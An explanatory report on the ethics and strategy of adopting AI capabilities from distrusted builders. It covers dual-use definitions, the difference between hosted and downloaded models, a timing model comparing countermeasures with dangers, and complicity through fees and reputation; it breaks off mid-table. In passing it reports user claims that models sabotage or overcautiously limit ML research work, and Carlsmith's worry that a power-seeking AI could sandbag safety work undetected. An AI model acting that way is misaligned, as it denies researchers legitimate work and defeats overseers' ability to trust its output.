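# Using AI Built by Actors One Distrusts: The Ethics and Strategy of Adopting Dual-Use Capabilities

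## What adopting another's AI capability means

Organisations that want AI development to go safely often depend on AI built by others, sometimes by developers they think are doing harm. Suppose a small safety institute tests AI models for dangerous behaviour and searches widely used software for security holes. It would do both jobs faster with the best model on the market, but the company that sells the model is racing to build stronger ones, and the institute has publicly argued for years that the race should stop. The institute has to decide whether to buy a subscription.

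The institute is the adopter here, which decides whether to use the capability, and the company is the builder, which developed it. Real organisations are in this position. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an open letter against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The statement says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". Its signatories include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute. In *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 names within a week. Any signatory who does technical safety work now has to decide whether to use Claude for it.

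### Dual use

A capability of this kind is dual-use, a term with two common meanings. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, trace the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which needed a word in the 1990s for technologies behind weapons of mass destruction that also had peaceful uses. Export law uses the term in a similar sense. The European Union's 2021 regulation, which Hähnel (2024) compares with three rival definitions in *Conceptualizing dual use*, covers items with both civil and military uses. In the broader sense, a technology is dual-use if people, whoever they are, can use it for both good and harm.

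The distinction between civilian and military use is a poor way to classify AI. Civilian users can do harm, as when police run face recognition on a crowd of protesters or a gang has a language model write its fraud letters. An army doctor who treats post-traumatic stress with a psychoactive drug, an example from *Limits of Dual Use* in Issues in Science and Technology, is a military user who does good. Software also moves from civilian to military use. Righetti and Boulanin point to ROS, a robotics system that its developers meant for civilian work and that now supports military robots, and to reports that both the American and the Chinese military use Meta's Llama models. In *Thorny Roses* (2023), Kaffee, Arora and colleagues concluded that the European definition of dual use fits only some projects in language AI.

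The broader sense has the opposite fault of covering almost everything. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) says AI is dual-use "in the same sense that human intelligence is", which is true but excludes nothing. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) object that criminals use kitchen knives in at least half of knife crimes, yet it would be very strange to hold the manufacturer responsible. They suggest reserving the term for technologies with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm, through malice or negligence. Forge (2010), in *A note on the definition of “dual use”*, had already argued for a similar restriction, with the classification depending on whether people are actually able and willing to misuse a thing, since misuse is always possible.

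A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, described dual-use models by the harms they could enable. Its description included models that substantially help non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and models that automatically find and exploit software flaws for attackers. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) borrows this description because there is no standard definition.

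In this report, a dual-use capability is an AI model, tool or method that can serve both protective ends and seriously harmful ones that people could and might actually pursue. When Kaffee and colleagues showed a draft definition to researchers in language AI, 56% of the 48 who completed the survey agreed with it, but most found it too vague, and some asked what "harmful" meant. More careful wording would only partly help, because people who agree on the wording can still disagree about whether, say, a border guard's face scanner does harm.

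Most writing on dual use is about well-meaning researchers whose work others misuse. Kaffee and colleagues define dual use as the malicious reuse of things that people developed without harmful intent. The safety institute has the reverse problem, since it has good intentions but suspects the builder's conduct. Hähnel includes this case in a matrix that pairs malevolent and benevolent researchers with malevolent and benevolent users. He calls the pairing of a bad researcher with a good user "highly problematic" and asks for a fuller description of it. He suggests that colleagues might talk the researcher out of the bad intention or push the researcher out of the job, but neither suggestion is much help to an outside customer.

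Adopting a capability, in the strict sense, means using it for what its builder made it to do, as when the institute pays for a coding model and has it write code. An adopter can also repurpose a capability by using it for a different end. For example, a security team might take a program that criminals wrote to produce fraudulent emails and train a spam filter on its output.

Repurposing a capability is often ethically cleaner, but the capability may still work exactly as it did before. A face-matching program identifies strangers whether the user is looking for a dissident or a lost child. Williams-Jones notes in *When Intent Isn't Enough* that contact-tracing tools, which developers built to protect public health during the COVID-19 pandemic, still raised fears of long-term surveillance. A builder's intentions, whether good or bad, do not guarantee that later use will match them. The adopter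 therefore has to look at what the capability does and what using it causes.

### A service, a copy or a technique

How much the builder still matters after adoption depends on whether the adopter gets access to a running service, a fixed copy of a model, or a published technique.

When an adopter uses a hosted service, the model stays on the builder's computers and the adopter sends it requests over the internet. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a company that hosts its model can still do: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. They argue for keeping the strongest models hosted because these controls stop misuse. The argument is good, but the company can use the same controls against a customer who criticizes it.

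Two episodes from June 2026 show that this control is real. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, it limited the model's help with building advanced AI and at first planned to hide those limits. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, users would not have seen that their requests had gone to a weaker model. Researchers protested, and by 11 June Dent (2026) reported in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* that the company was giving up the policy. The next day Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from the model, and it temporarily cut off every customer to comply. An adopter who relies on a service is therefore also exposed to any government that can give the builder orders.

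Suspicion continued after the reversal. In November the engineer Pietro Schirano complained that Claude models "try to sabotage the work at every stage" when people use them for machine-learning research. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company does not degrade such answers while the model is running, but that it did limit some AI research skills when training its newer model, Fable 5.2 (Pearl, 2026, *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*). One user's complaint is weak evidence of sabotage, but the spokesperson's reply is better evidence of something milder, that the builder decides which of the adopter's tasks the model will be good at. A safety institute whose work is machine-learning research has reason to care about that.

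A builder has less control over a fixed copy of a model. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training that determine its answers, and anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without the builder's servers. Toh and Jain point out that the builder loses every lever on their list over a downloaded copy. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) notes that the builder does not by default see what users ask. The builder also has little ability to take the model back. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run models at home, suggests why users value this. One member complained that unannounced updates to a commercial service had broken their workflows. Another, working on a therapy application, needed patients' words to stay on a local machine. A third estimated that processing 8 billion tokens (the word-pieces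 that models read and write) cost $20 in electricity at home and $400 through the cheapest service.

Downloading a model does not fully separate the adopter from its builder. The builder chose the training data and usually does not publish it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that anyone who builds on an open-weight model inherits its flaws. When the builder of a hosted model finds a fault, it can correct it for all users at once, but the owner of a copy has to learn of the correction and install it. Open models are also usually weaker, though the same report put the gap to the best closed models at less than a year. An adopter who uses a downloadable model through the builder's own website gains no independence, because the builder has the same control as it would over any other hosted model.

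A builder has the least control over an adopter that uses a published technique. The adopter reads how the builder trained or tested a system and does the same with its own data and machines. The builder cannot cut off access by closing an account, and the adopter receives no file that could contain a hidden fault, although the method itself may be a bad one. The builder still gets the credit. The adopter has to do more of the work. Righetti and Boulanin observe that a theoretical paper takes more effort to misuse than a mature software package, and the same must be true of using it well. Papers also leave out some of the necessary skill, which Hähnel calls tacit knowledge, so an adopter may end up hiring the builder's former staff or writing to its engineers for advice.

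### Kinds of distrusted builder

One may distrust a builder because it has harmful aims, is reckless, or is unaccountable. A builder with harmful aims intends to do harm, like a gang that writes software for fraud or a ministry that commissions a system for tracking dissidents. A reckless builder does not intend harm but knowingly exposes other people to a serious risk of it. A merely unaccountable builder may have decent aims and careful habits, but nobody outside can check this or correct the builder if it goes wrong.

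An adopter should fear different things depending on why it distrusts the builder. A builder with harmful aims might plant something in the product. A reckless company has no obvious reason to do that to a paying customer, but it may well spend the customer's money on the next, more dangerous model. An unaccountable company could turn out to be acceptable once it lets auditors in. Hähnel's matrix includes only malevolent and benevolent actors, so it has no good place for reckless or unaccountable ones, which seem to account for most of the hard AI cases.

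People disagree about how to classify some developers, including Anthropic. The signatories of the November statement call its conduct reckless. Anthropic's position, as the Center for AI Safety summarised it in June, is that the world should have the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI development, but that the company will not pause alone because the "least cautious" developers would then catch up. People who accept this argument see Anthropic as a careful developer in a bad race, while those who reject it will reply that every company in a race can make the same argument.

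The signatories do not all share one complaint. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, notes that they include accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible and so presumably do not object to the speed of development. The institute might not escape the problem by buying from a rival instead. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, was resigning because he thought both companies cared more about beating competitors than about safety.

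Another reason firms under authoritarian governments are hard to classify is that their engineers may only want a good product and a large market, while the state can demand things of the firm that the engineers would never choose. Part of the disagreement is whether to judge such a builder by the firm or by the state.

### Four test cases

Four cases make it easier to see which worry is doing the work in an argument.

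The paid service is the institute's own problem: a subscription to the strongest model available, from a company that the adopter thinks reckless.

The downloaded model comes from a firm under an authoritarian government. Its weights are open, and the adopter runs it on its own machines. The obvious real examples are the models released by the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Alibaba. Suppose a research group wants such a model to study how models come to deceive people, and needs the weights for its experiments. The group pays the firm nothing and sends it no data.

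In the face-search case, the adopter is a relief agency that wants to identify unconscious patients and children who have lost their parents after an earthquake. A company offers software that matches a face against a vast collection of photographs, which it gathered without asking the people in them, as real firms have done. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) lists phone unlocking, border control and covert monitoring among the uses of face recognition, and disaster relief is not safely separate from these. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) warns that data, algorithms and categories migrate between civil and military uses. Longo wrote this for a Dutch project that develops drone swarms for both soldiers and rescue workers.

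The abandoned tool comes from a group that no longer exists. Suppose a criminal gang trained a program on stolen letters to write convincing fraudulent ones, and then broke up. A security charity has found the program and wants to train its filters on the program's output.

The table compares these cases on four worries: that using the capability helps its builder, that the adopter profits from a past wrong (philosophers call this appropriation), that the capability has hidden faults, and that the way it normally works is objectionable.

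| Case | Help to the builder | Past wrong | Hidden faults | Harmful working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid service | Yes: fees, data, reputation | Possibly, in the training data | Yes, and the builder can change the model at any time | Not in ordinary use |
| Downloaded model | Little: no fee, some prestige | Possibly, in the training data | Yes, the main worry | Not in ordinary use |
| Face-search tool | Yes, if the agency pays or endorses it | Yes | Yes, such as false matches | Yes |
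| Abandoned tool | None | Yes | Yes, with nobody left to repair them | Depends on what the charity does with the output |

The entries are first judgements, and some are debatable. They are mainly useful for comparing cases. Someone who would refuse even the abandoned tool must have an objection other than helping its builder. If someone rejects the paid service but accepts the downloaded model, they are probably concerned about helping the builder or about who can switch the model off.

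People deciding whether to use AI from a builder they distrust tend to take one of three positions. Some would use whatever helps, because they think protection is urgent and the priority should be speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones (differential technological development). Others refuse on principle to deal with such builders or benefit from what they did, even when refusing reduces safety. The rest would use a distrusted builder's work under conditions, but disagree about what the conditions should be.

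## The case for adoption: getting protection in place sooner

People who would use whatever helps, wherever it comes from, usually have an argument about timing in mind. It goes like this.

1. Dangerous AI capabilities will arrive whether or not safety-minded people use AI.
2. Protective work can keep pace with them only if it gets AI labour of comparable quality.
3. That labour is available mainly from builders whom the adopter distrusts.
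4. Refusing it slows protection more than it slows the danger.

Therefore the adopter should use it. The argument also assumes that the order in which technologies arrive matters more than the overall pace of technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward this idea, called differential technological development, in 2002. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a version in 2023 called d/acc, which favours defensive, decentralised and democratic technologies. An adopter can accept the idea without thinking well of the builder. The safety institute can believe that a company is reckless and still believe that the institute's use of its model does more for software security than for the company's next model.

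### AI for AI safety

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the fullest defence of the second premise in *AI for AI Safety* (2025). He describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, AI systems do more and more of the research that makes AI more capable, so each generation helps to build the next one faster. In the safety loop, people use AI that they can already control to get better at making systems safe, judging how risky they are, and holding back development when continuing would be unsafe. This lets them safely use a more capable system, which helps them improve further. The hope is that the safety loop will either outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it.

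Capabilities research will soon have huge amounts of fast AI labour. If safety research still depends on human researchers, who are slow and scarce, Carlsmith expects it to fall behind unless the safety problem is easy or developers slow down a great deal. He doubts the world will manage a long global pause. He thinks refusing AI labour now would mean giving up "the most powerful tool in the toolbox", though he adds that it is also the most dangerous.

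Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" for using AI in safety work, a stage at which AI is capable enough to improve that work radically but could not overpower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. If the world can slow AI development only to a limited extent, he suggests doing so at that stage. Humans would have to do most of the work themselves during an earlier pause, while a later one would mean working with systems that could take control if they chose to. He admits that the sweet spot may not exist, that AI may pass through it too fast for anyone to benefit, and that plans to race toward danger and slow down at the last second "justifiably invite skepticism".

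Carlsmith's picture fits an AI company better than it fits an outside customer. In a comment on the essay, the researcher John Wentworth objected that every developer has its own limit on what it can safely build, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. A company can apply a safety finding to its next model, but the institute can only publish it, and a builder that the institute considers reckless is the least likely to act on it. Security work depends less on the builder's goodwill, since the institute can send a fix directly to the software's maintainers, and the fix works against every attacker.

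Some people reject the second premise. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at least as of early 2024, thought that humanity should find ways to make people smarter before trying to align advanced AI (give it goals that people can live with). Others have argued that AI must already be aligned before anyone can safely use it for alignment research. In the next essay of his series, Carlsmith replies that building an AI that does alignment research as well as the top experts is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so people who could build the superintelligence unaided could build the AI researcher first and have its help with the rest. This seems right as a claim about what is possible, but it is less reassuring about what people in a hurry will do with research they cannot properly check. The dispute mostly doesn't affect the case for using AI in security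 work, because current models clearly can do some of it.

### AI tools for existential security

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt consider a wider range of protective tools in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They look for applications that would help humanity get through risks to its survival, and find three promising groups:

- Epistemic tools help people to see problems coming, for example by forecasting the effects of a new technology or checking facts.
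- Coordination tools help rivals to make and keep agreements. An AI negotiator might find a deal that both sides prefer to racing, and an AI arms inspector might verify a treaty without leaking secrets.
- Risk-targeted tools work on a particular danger, as automated safety research, stronger information security and surveillance for new pandemics do.

The market will eventually produce most valuable applications, so nobody should expect to bring one forward by decades. Forethought thinks the gain may be only weeks or a few months for commercially obvious tools, and many months or even years for neglected ones. Even a small gain could be important when AI is improving quickly, because a few months may determine whether a protective capability arrives before the danger it is meant to counter.

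Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also claim that people can often speed up a good application unilaterally, whereas delaying a bad one tends to need consensus. *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) explains that one developer's breakthrough is enough to introduce a technology, and that if campaigners discourage some investors, others may step in. Speeding up an application also makes fewer enemies than delaying one. They suggest that around 30% of people who work on existential risk should focus on good applications today.

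An adopter's freedom to act alone is limited because somebody else usually owns the model underneath the tool and can withdraw it. But several of the methods Forethought recommends do not tie the adopter to any one builder. The institute could collect examples of good security reviews, write tests for negotiation software, or design an interface that officials would use. This work would still be useful if a better or more trustworthy model came out next year. The institute could therefore get some of the acceleration described in the timing argument without adopting anything from the builder it distrusts.

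### A worked example

Suppose that attackers will have a tool for breaking into a common industrial control system in month 12, and that defenders will have a way to block it in month 14. The system is then exposed for two months. If the defenders adopt the best available AI model, they finish their countermeasure three months sooner, in month 11. Adoption also speeds up AI development in general a little, which brings the attack forward by half a month, to month 11.5. The defenders are now ready two weeks before the attackers.

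Let *D* be the date of the danger and *C* the date of the countermeasure, and let adoption bring them forward by *d* and *c*. The countermeasure arrives first if *C* − *c* < *D* − *d*, which is the same as:

*c* − *d* > *C* − *D*

For adoption to reverse the order, the difference between the two speed-ups must exceed the original gap. Here the difference is 2.5 months and the gap is 2, so the order reverses. With a slightly smaller difference or a slightly larger gap, it would stay the same.

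| What adoption does | Countermeasure ready | Danger arrives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no adoption) | Month 14 | Month 12 | Exposed for 2 months |
| Countermeasure 3 months sooner, danger 0.5 sooner | Month 11 | Month 11.5 | Ready half a month early |
| Countermeasure 2 months sooner, danger 0.5 sooner | Month 12 | Month 11.5 | Exposed for half a month |
| Countermeasure 3 months sooner but takes 1 month to install, danger 0.5 sooner | Month 12 | Month 11.5 | Exposed for half a month |
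| Countermeasure 1 month sooner, danger 2 months sooner | Month 13 | Month 10 | Exposed for 3 months |

Adoption can help even when the danger still arrives before the countermeasure. Cutting the exposure from two months to two weeks helps a lot if the harm builds up day by day, as it does with fraud, but much less if the first attack does most of the damage. An earlier attack also leaves everyone less time for other preparations. Adoption makes things worse when it brings the danger forward by more than the countermeasure, as in the bottom row.

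In practice nobody knows how far apart the danger and the countermeasure will arrive. Suppose the gap is equally likely to be anywhere from six months in the defenders' favour to six months in the attackers' favour. A net gain of 2.5 months for the defenders then has a 2.5/12, or about 21%, chance of making the countermeasure arrive first when it would otherwise have been late. A gain that large would require adoption across an entire field. One small institute might gain a day, which on the same assumption would make that difference about once in 365 cases. A small chance of preventing a disaster can still justify a subscription, but only if the net gain is positive. If the institute's use speeds up the danger more than the countermeasure, the same calculation gives the chance that it causes the disaster.

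For the downloaded model *d* is close to zero, and for the abandoned tool it is zero, so almost any protective benefit favours adopting them. The paid service is the difficult case, because *d* includes whatever benefit the builder gets from the institute's fees. The face-search tool hardly fits the example, because although the relief agency can argue from urgency, that urgency comes from injuries and not from a rival technology.

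### What current models add

The most careful recent measurement bearing on the real size of *c* concerns research in general. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose and interpret experiments in AI research. It used eight new tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test designed the experiments, while a separate model, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked under the same limits with the same coding model, and the best human attempt on each task became the standard.

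Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, using computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the expert standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, against $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continues, a model six months behind the best will be a quarter as efficient. This supports the third premise, because an institute that avoids the leading companies would give up a lot, even though the best downloadable models are less than a year behind.

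The study has limits that matter for protective work. Its tasks had a clear score, which real safety problems often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the older Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The quality of the models' final results has also improved more slowly than their efficiency, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. None of the 540 classified model submissions contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the human submissions. The models were good at competent, fairly conventional research, and much safety work is of that kind. Opus 5.5 also refused to do one of the eight tasks, and an institute that studies dangerous behaviour should expect similar refusals.

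Security provides more direct evidence because the work itself produces protection. Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves as intended. Such proofs had previously taken experts years, which made them impractical for most software.

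The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source code by fuzzing, which means feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can try only some of the possible inputs, so the team restated each test as a claim about every input up to a certain size, and Claude wrote the proof. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the attempt also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and that Claude prepared fixes for them. One was a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library.

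EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees cover 239 entry points (places where a test feeds data into the code), but only for inputs under 64 megabytes and programs running one task at a time on a simplified model of a particular kind of computer. The libraries may have other bugs, but the project took only a few weeks.

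Proofs of this sort suit a distrustful adopter well. The Rocq kernel, a small, separate program, checked each one, so the adopter can accept that a proof is valid without trusting Claude or Anthropic. The adopter still has to trust the kernel and confirm that the team proved the right thing. Proofs also help defenders more than attackers, because an attacker gains little from learning that a program cannot crash.

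A list of undiscovered flaws, by contrast, is useful to whoever gets it first. In February, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source libraries. By May a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, had flagged 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of them estimated to be of high or critical severity. *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) reported Anthropic's warning that confirming, disclosing and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. This is the installation delay from the table. If maintainers are already overwhelmed, finding bugs faster does little to speed up protection and may speed up attacks.

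Anthropic ran much of this research itself, so users of the repaired libraries benefit whether or not the safety institute subscribes. To show that adoption matters, one has to point to work that the builder would not do, or would not do credibly, most obviously testing its own models for dangerous behaviour.

### Does adoption speed up the danger?

There is much less evidence about *d*. The half month in the example is an assumption, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure.

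In the Forethought appendices, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt address the worry that any useful application might speed up AI as a whole. They answer that some tools, such as automated negotiators, are peripheral to AI progress. Building one might attract investment to AI, but it would also draw talented people away from more central work, so the net effect is probably very small. Automated research is different, because methods developed in one area can help in another. There, they would weigh the benefit of having the tool earlier against the benefit of the extra time the world would have without it. They add that the tool will be worth it in some circumstances, however bad one thinks faster AI is. That is probably true, but the institute can't tell from it whether it is in those circumstances.

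The timing argument depends on when dangerous capabilities arrive, so the first premise also has to be more specific than the claim that they will arrive eventually. It has to be that the adopter's refusal would not delay them much. This is almost certainly true for a single customer. It is less obvious for a large group acting together, which people who sign open letters are trying to create. If they could bring about a pause of several years, it would outweigh every number in the table.

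Carlsmith worries that talk of AI for safety will give developers cover to push ahead and will distract people from restraint, which he considers extremely important even if AI turns out to be good at alignment research. The usual reply is that the institute can use the model and also campaign for a pause. This works as long as the campaign does not depend on refusing the product and the fees do not matter much to the builder.

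### Help for the wrong kind of research

Even if adoption does little to speed up AI in general, the same model may help capabilities researchers more than safety researchers. The fourth premise would then be doubtful, because the spread of good research tools would widen the gap that adopters are trying to close.

Carlsmith explains why this might happen. AI is easiest to use where people can check its work, and much capabilities research can be checked by seeing whether a new training method improves a score. Many safety experiments are like ordinary science, which is harder to judge, though people have a good record of doing so. The hardest part of safety research is conceptual and closer to philosophy, and there may be no way to test it except for people to think about it.

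Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, complained of this imbalance in *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024). Claude was useful to him for programming, but when he asked about technical safety work he would "just get garbage". The models he used are now very old, but more recent tests still show a weakness in choosing what to study. In August 2026 Anthropic published TASTE, a test with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments, in which the model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers prefer. Models did worse than other human researchers, who agreed with the benchmark's choices an estimated 77% of the time. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals written by six models with what researchers went on to publish. The models matched the broad directions of the published work but were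 far behind on concrete approaches.

So current models can beat experts at pursuing a fixed goal but are worse than human researchers at deciding which safety experiment is worth doing. One would expect this pattern if AI helped capabilities more than safety, but these studies do not prove that it does, because they use different methods and IdeaTaste does not single out safety research.

The best reply is that adopters should supply the judgement themselves. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues for this in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025). He distinguishes automating research, including the ideas, from automating a procedure that people have already designed. He doubted that the models of the time could do the former, but thought that many procedures were ready to automate. A model can write thousands of test scenarios,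 attack another model to find its weaknesses, or check an agent's actions for signs of trouble. A team that builds the procedure in advance can plug in each new model on the day of release and use it to make the next one safer. On this view, *c* depends heavily on the adopter's preparation, and an institute that buys a subscription without a plan may get very little from it.

### Relying on work that nobody has checked

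A countermeasure that doesn't work is worse than a late one, because defenders believe they are safe and stop looking for another. In the example, *c* would be zero and *d* would still be half a month.

Current models can mistake noise for a real improvement. In the TasteVal experiments, the best human researchers first measured how much their results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation. A safety team that accepted the model's conclusions could easily adopt a safeguard whose apparent benefit was due to chance.

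Proofs have limits too. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out that a proof establishes only what people wrote down about a model of the program. If they described the wrong behaviour, or left out part of the computer, the program can have a serious bug even though the proof is flawless. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still necessary, but the logical point is sound.

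Carlsmith adds two worries about more capable systems. An AI that wanted power might deliberately do worse on safety work than on other tasks, and people might not be able to tell. Even a well-behaved AI could leave people with a weaker understanding of their own safeguards, making them less able to notice when something goes wrong. He proposes starting with research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, then using the results to improve their methods for checking the rest. This is sensible, but checking takes time, which reduces the speed-up adopters hoped for. If a model saves three months but its work takes one month to check, the countermeasure arrives only two months sooner, which is no longer enough in the example.

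### Protective tools that concentrate power

The timing argument separates protective technologies from dangerous ones, but some tools are both. Forethought warns that better coordination tools could help small cliques gain and keep power to everyone else's detriment. Tools that make promises binding could also make threats binding, and might set off a race to extort concessions. They could also commit humanity to choices before it is wise enough to make them. Carlsmith likewise calls using AI to militarily enforce limits on AI one of the scariest applications on his list.

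A tool that verifies treaties for one government and tracks dissidents for another has the same speed-up on both sides, so in the example's terms *c* − *d* is zero and adoption closes no gap. Supporters of adoption can reply that they may choose among tools. Buterin's d/acc approach favours decentralised technologies partly for this reason, and Forethought looks for forms of monitoring that protect privacy. A repaired software library protects everyone who installs it and gives nobody control over anyone else, so speeding it up is much safer than speeding up a system for watching people. The face-search tool is such a system, and if the relief agency pays to make it faster and more accurate for earthquake victims, the company can sell the same improvement to the police.

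## Whether use supports the builder: money, data, standing and boycotts

If the relief agency's fees help a face-search company improve what it sells to the police, the agency bears some responsibility for what the police do with it. Many people object to using distrusted builders' products on this ground. Their argument has four premises.

1. Using the capability gives the builder something.
2. The builder does more harm because of it.
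3. The adopter's share of that harm is large enough to matter.
4. Nothing else about the adoption cancels it.

Therefore the adopter should refuse. The timing argument denies the fourth premise, since the protection may outweigh the help given to the builder. People who say that their $20 makes no difference deny the third. Someone who downloads a model instead of paying for one is trying to make the first premise false. That premise is already false for the abandoned tool, because a gang that has broken up cannot receive anything. The charity might still be wrong to profit from the gang's old crimes, but that is a separate objection.

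### Formal and material cooperation

Catholic moral philosophy distinguishes between formal and material cooperation in cases like these. Formal cooperation means helping a wrongdoer while sharing the wrongful intention, and is always wrong on the Catholic view. Material cooperation means helping without sharing the intention, and may be right or wrong.

Cooperation can be formal even when the motive is good. In *Cooperation in evil or complicity in evil?*, Watt (2021) imagines someone who advises a violent criminal to shoot only at the victim's legs. The adviser wants to reduce the harm but still intends the criminal to shoot, so the cooperation is formal. Telling the criminal what not to do would be different.

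Watt's example of material cooperation is a taxi driver who takes a woman to an abortion clinic, intending only to reach the address. Watt, who thinks abortion is wrong, says that the fare alone does not justify the trip. Readers who disagree with Watt about abortion can imagine a passenger on the way to a burglary. In a milder case, a manager dictates a reprimand to a secretary who will type it with spiteful glee. The manager does nothing wrong, because the secretary also has good reasons to type the letter.

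Most adoption of AI is at most material cooperation, because the user does not intend the builder's wrongdoing. The safety institute, for example, wants to find security holes and would be glad if the company took its money and stopped racing. But cooperation becomes formal when the customer intends what makes the company objectionable. The relief agency would do this if it asked the face-search company to gather more photographs from the earthquake region without the consent of the people in them.

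Advice to builders is harder to classify. Suppose the institute thinks nobody should train the next model, but tells the company to train it with a certain safeguard. By analogy with the gunman, this advice is formal cooperation, whereas "don't train it without the safeguard" is not. That distinction would rule out much ordinary safety advice, and many people outside this tradition will doubt that so much can depend on the wording.

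Watt also counts as formal cooperation some cases in which the intended act is wrong only because of its circumstances. In one example, a spy tricks an enemy soldier into pulling a harmless lever that the soldier believes will gas civilians. Watt calls the spy's act formal cooperation because the soldier, given what he believes, has no good reason to pull the lever. A customer is in a position similar to the spy's if it presses a company to release a model early, knowing that the company considers the release dangerous and has no good reason for it. A team that only prepares to use each new model on release day, as Hobbhahn recommends, foresees the release but doesn't ask for it.

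Adoption may still be wrong even if it counts as material cooperation. Watt says such cooperation calls for "a weighing of pros and cons", including the message it sends to other people. She quotes Archbishop Anthony Fisher's warning that avoiding all cooperation in evil would mean abandoning almost every area of life, and could itself be a sin of omission. The institute therefore has to ask how much its use helps the builder.

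### What the builder gets

The most obvious way users support a builder is by paying fees. A $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year, and a research team that runs many AI agents can spend far more. This money matters even to the largest companies. Futurism reported that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had warned that the company might be unable to pay for future computing contracts unless it soon earned much more.

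The builder also gets data. It learns from requests what customers want and where the model fails, and some contracts allow it to train on the requests. A safety institute's requests are unusually informative because they include the attacks it tries and the faults it finds. The builder might use them to make the model safer, but a more reliable model is also easier to sell. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen argues that when safety research is done inside AI companies, the methods it produces for inspecting and aligning models can help turn them into products.

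Users who pay nothing still appear in the growth figures a company shows investors. According to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in December, of whom roughly one in twelve paid. Earlier in the year Nolan (2026), in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, wrote that a shrinking share of users could complicate OpenAI's plans to go public. A free user uses computing time that the company pays for but also raises its user count, so it is hard to say whether cancelling a free account hurts or helps the company.

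The last kind of help is respectability. Ellen uses "safety-washing" to describe how looking serious about safety helps AI companies recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and win customers. A commenter on the essay had a similar worry about 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and lists jobs at AI companies. People know it for wanting to do good, so its recommendation may create a halo effect for the employer. An 80,000 Hours staff member had already told Ellen that working at such a company can be the best career step for some readers.

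Another commenter defended taking these jobs by arguing that somebody less worried about safety would otherwise fill them, and that worried employees gradually change what an organisation believes. Neither argument applies to customers, since the institute's subscription does not keep a careless customer out or give the institute a voice in the company's meetings. But an ordinary customer adds much less to the company's respectability than an employee does, and can avoid most of that effect by refusing to appear in advertisements or give testimonials. Avoiding it is harder for a well-known critic, because the company can point out that even its critics use the product.

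| What the builder gets | Paid service | Free account | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
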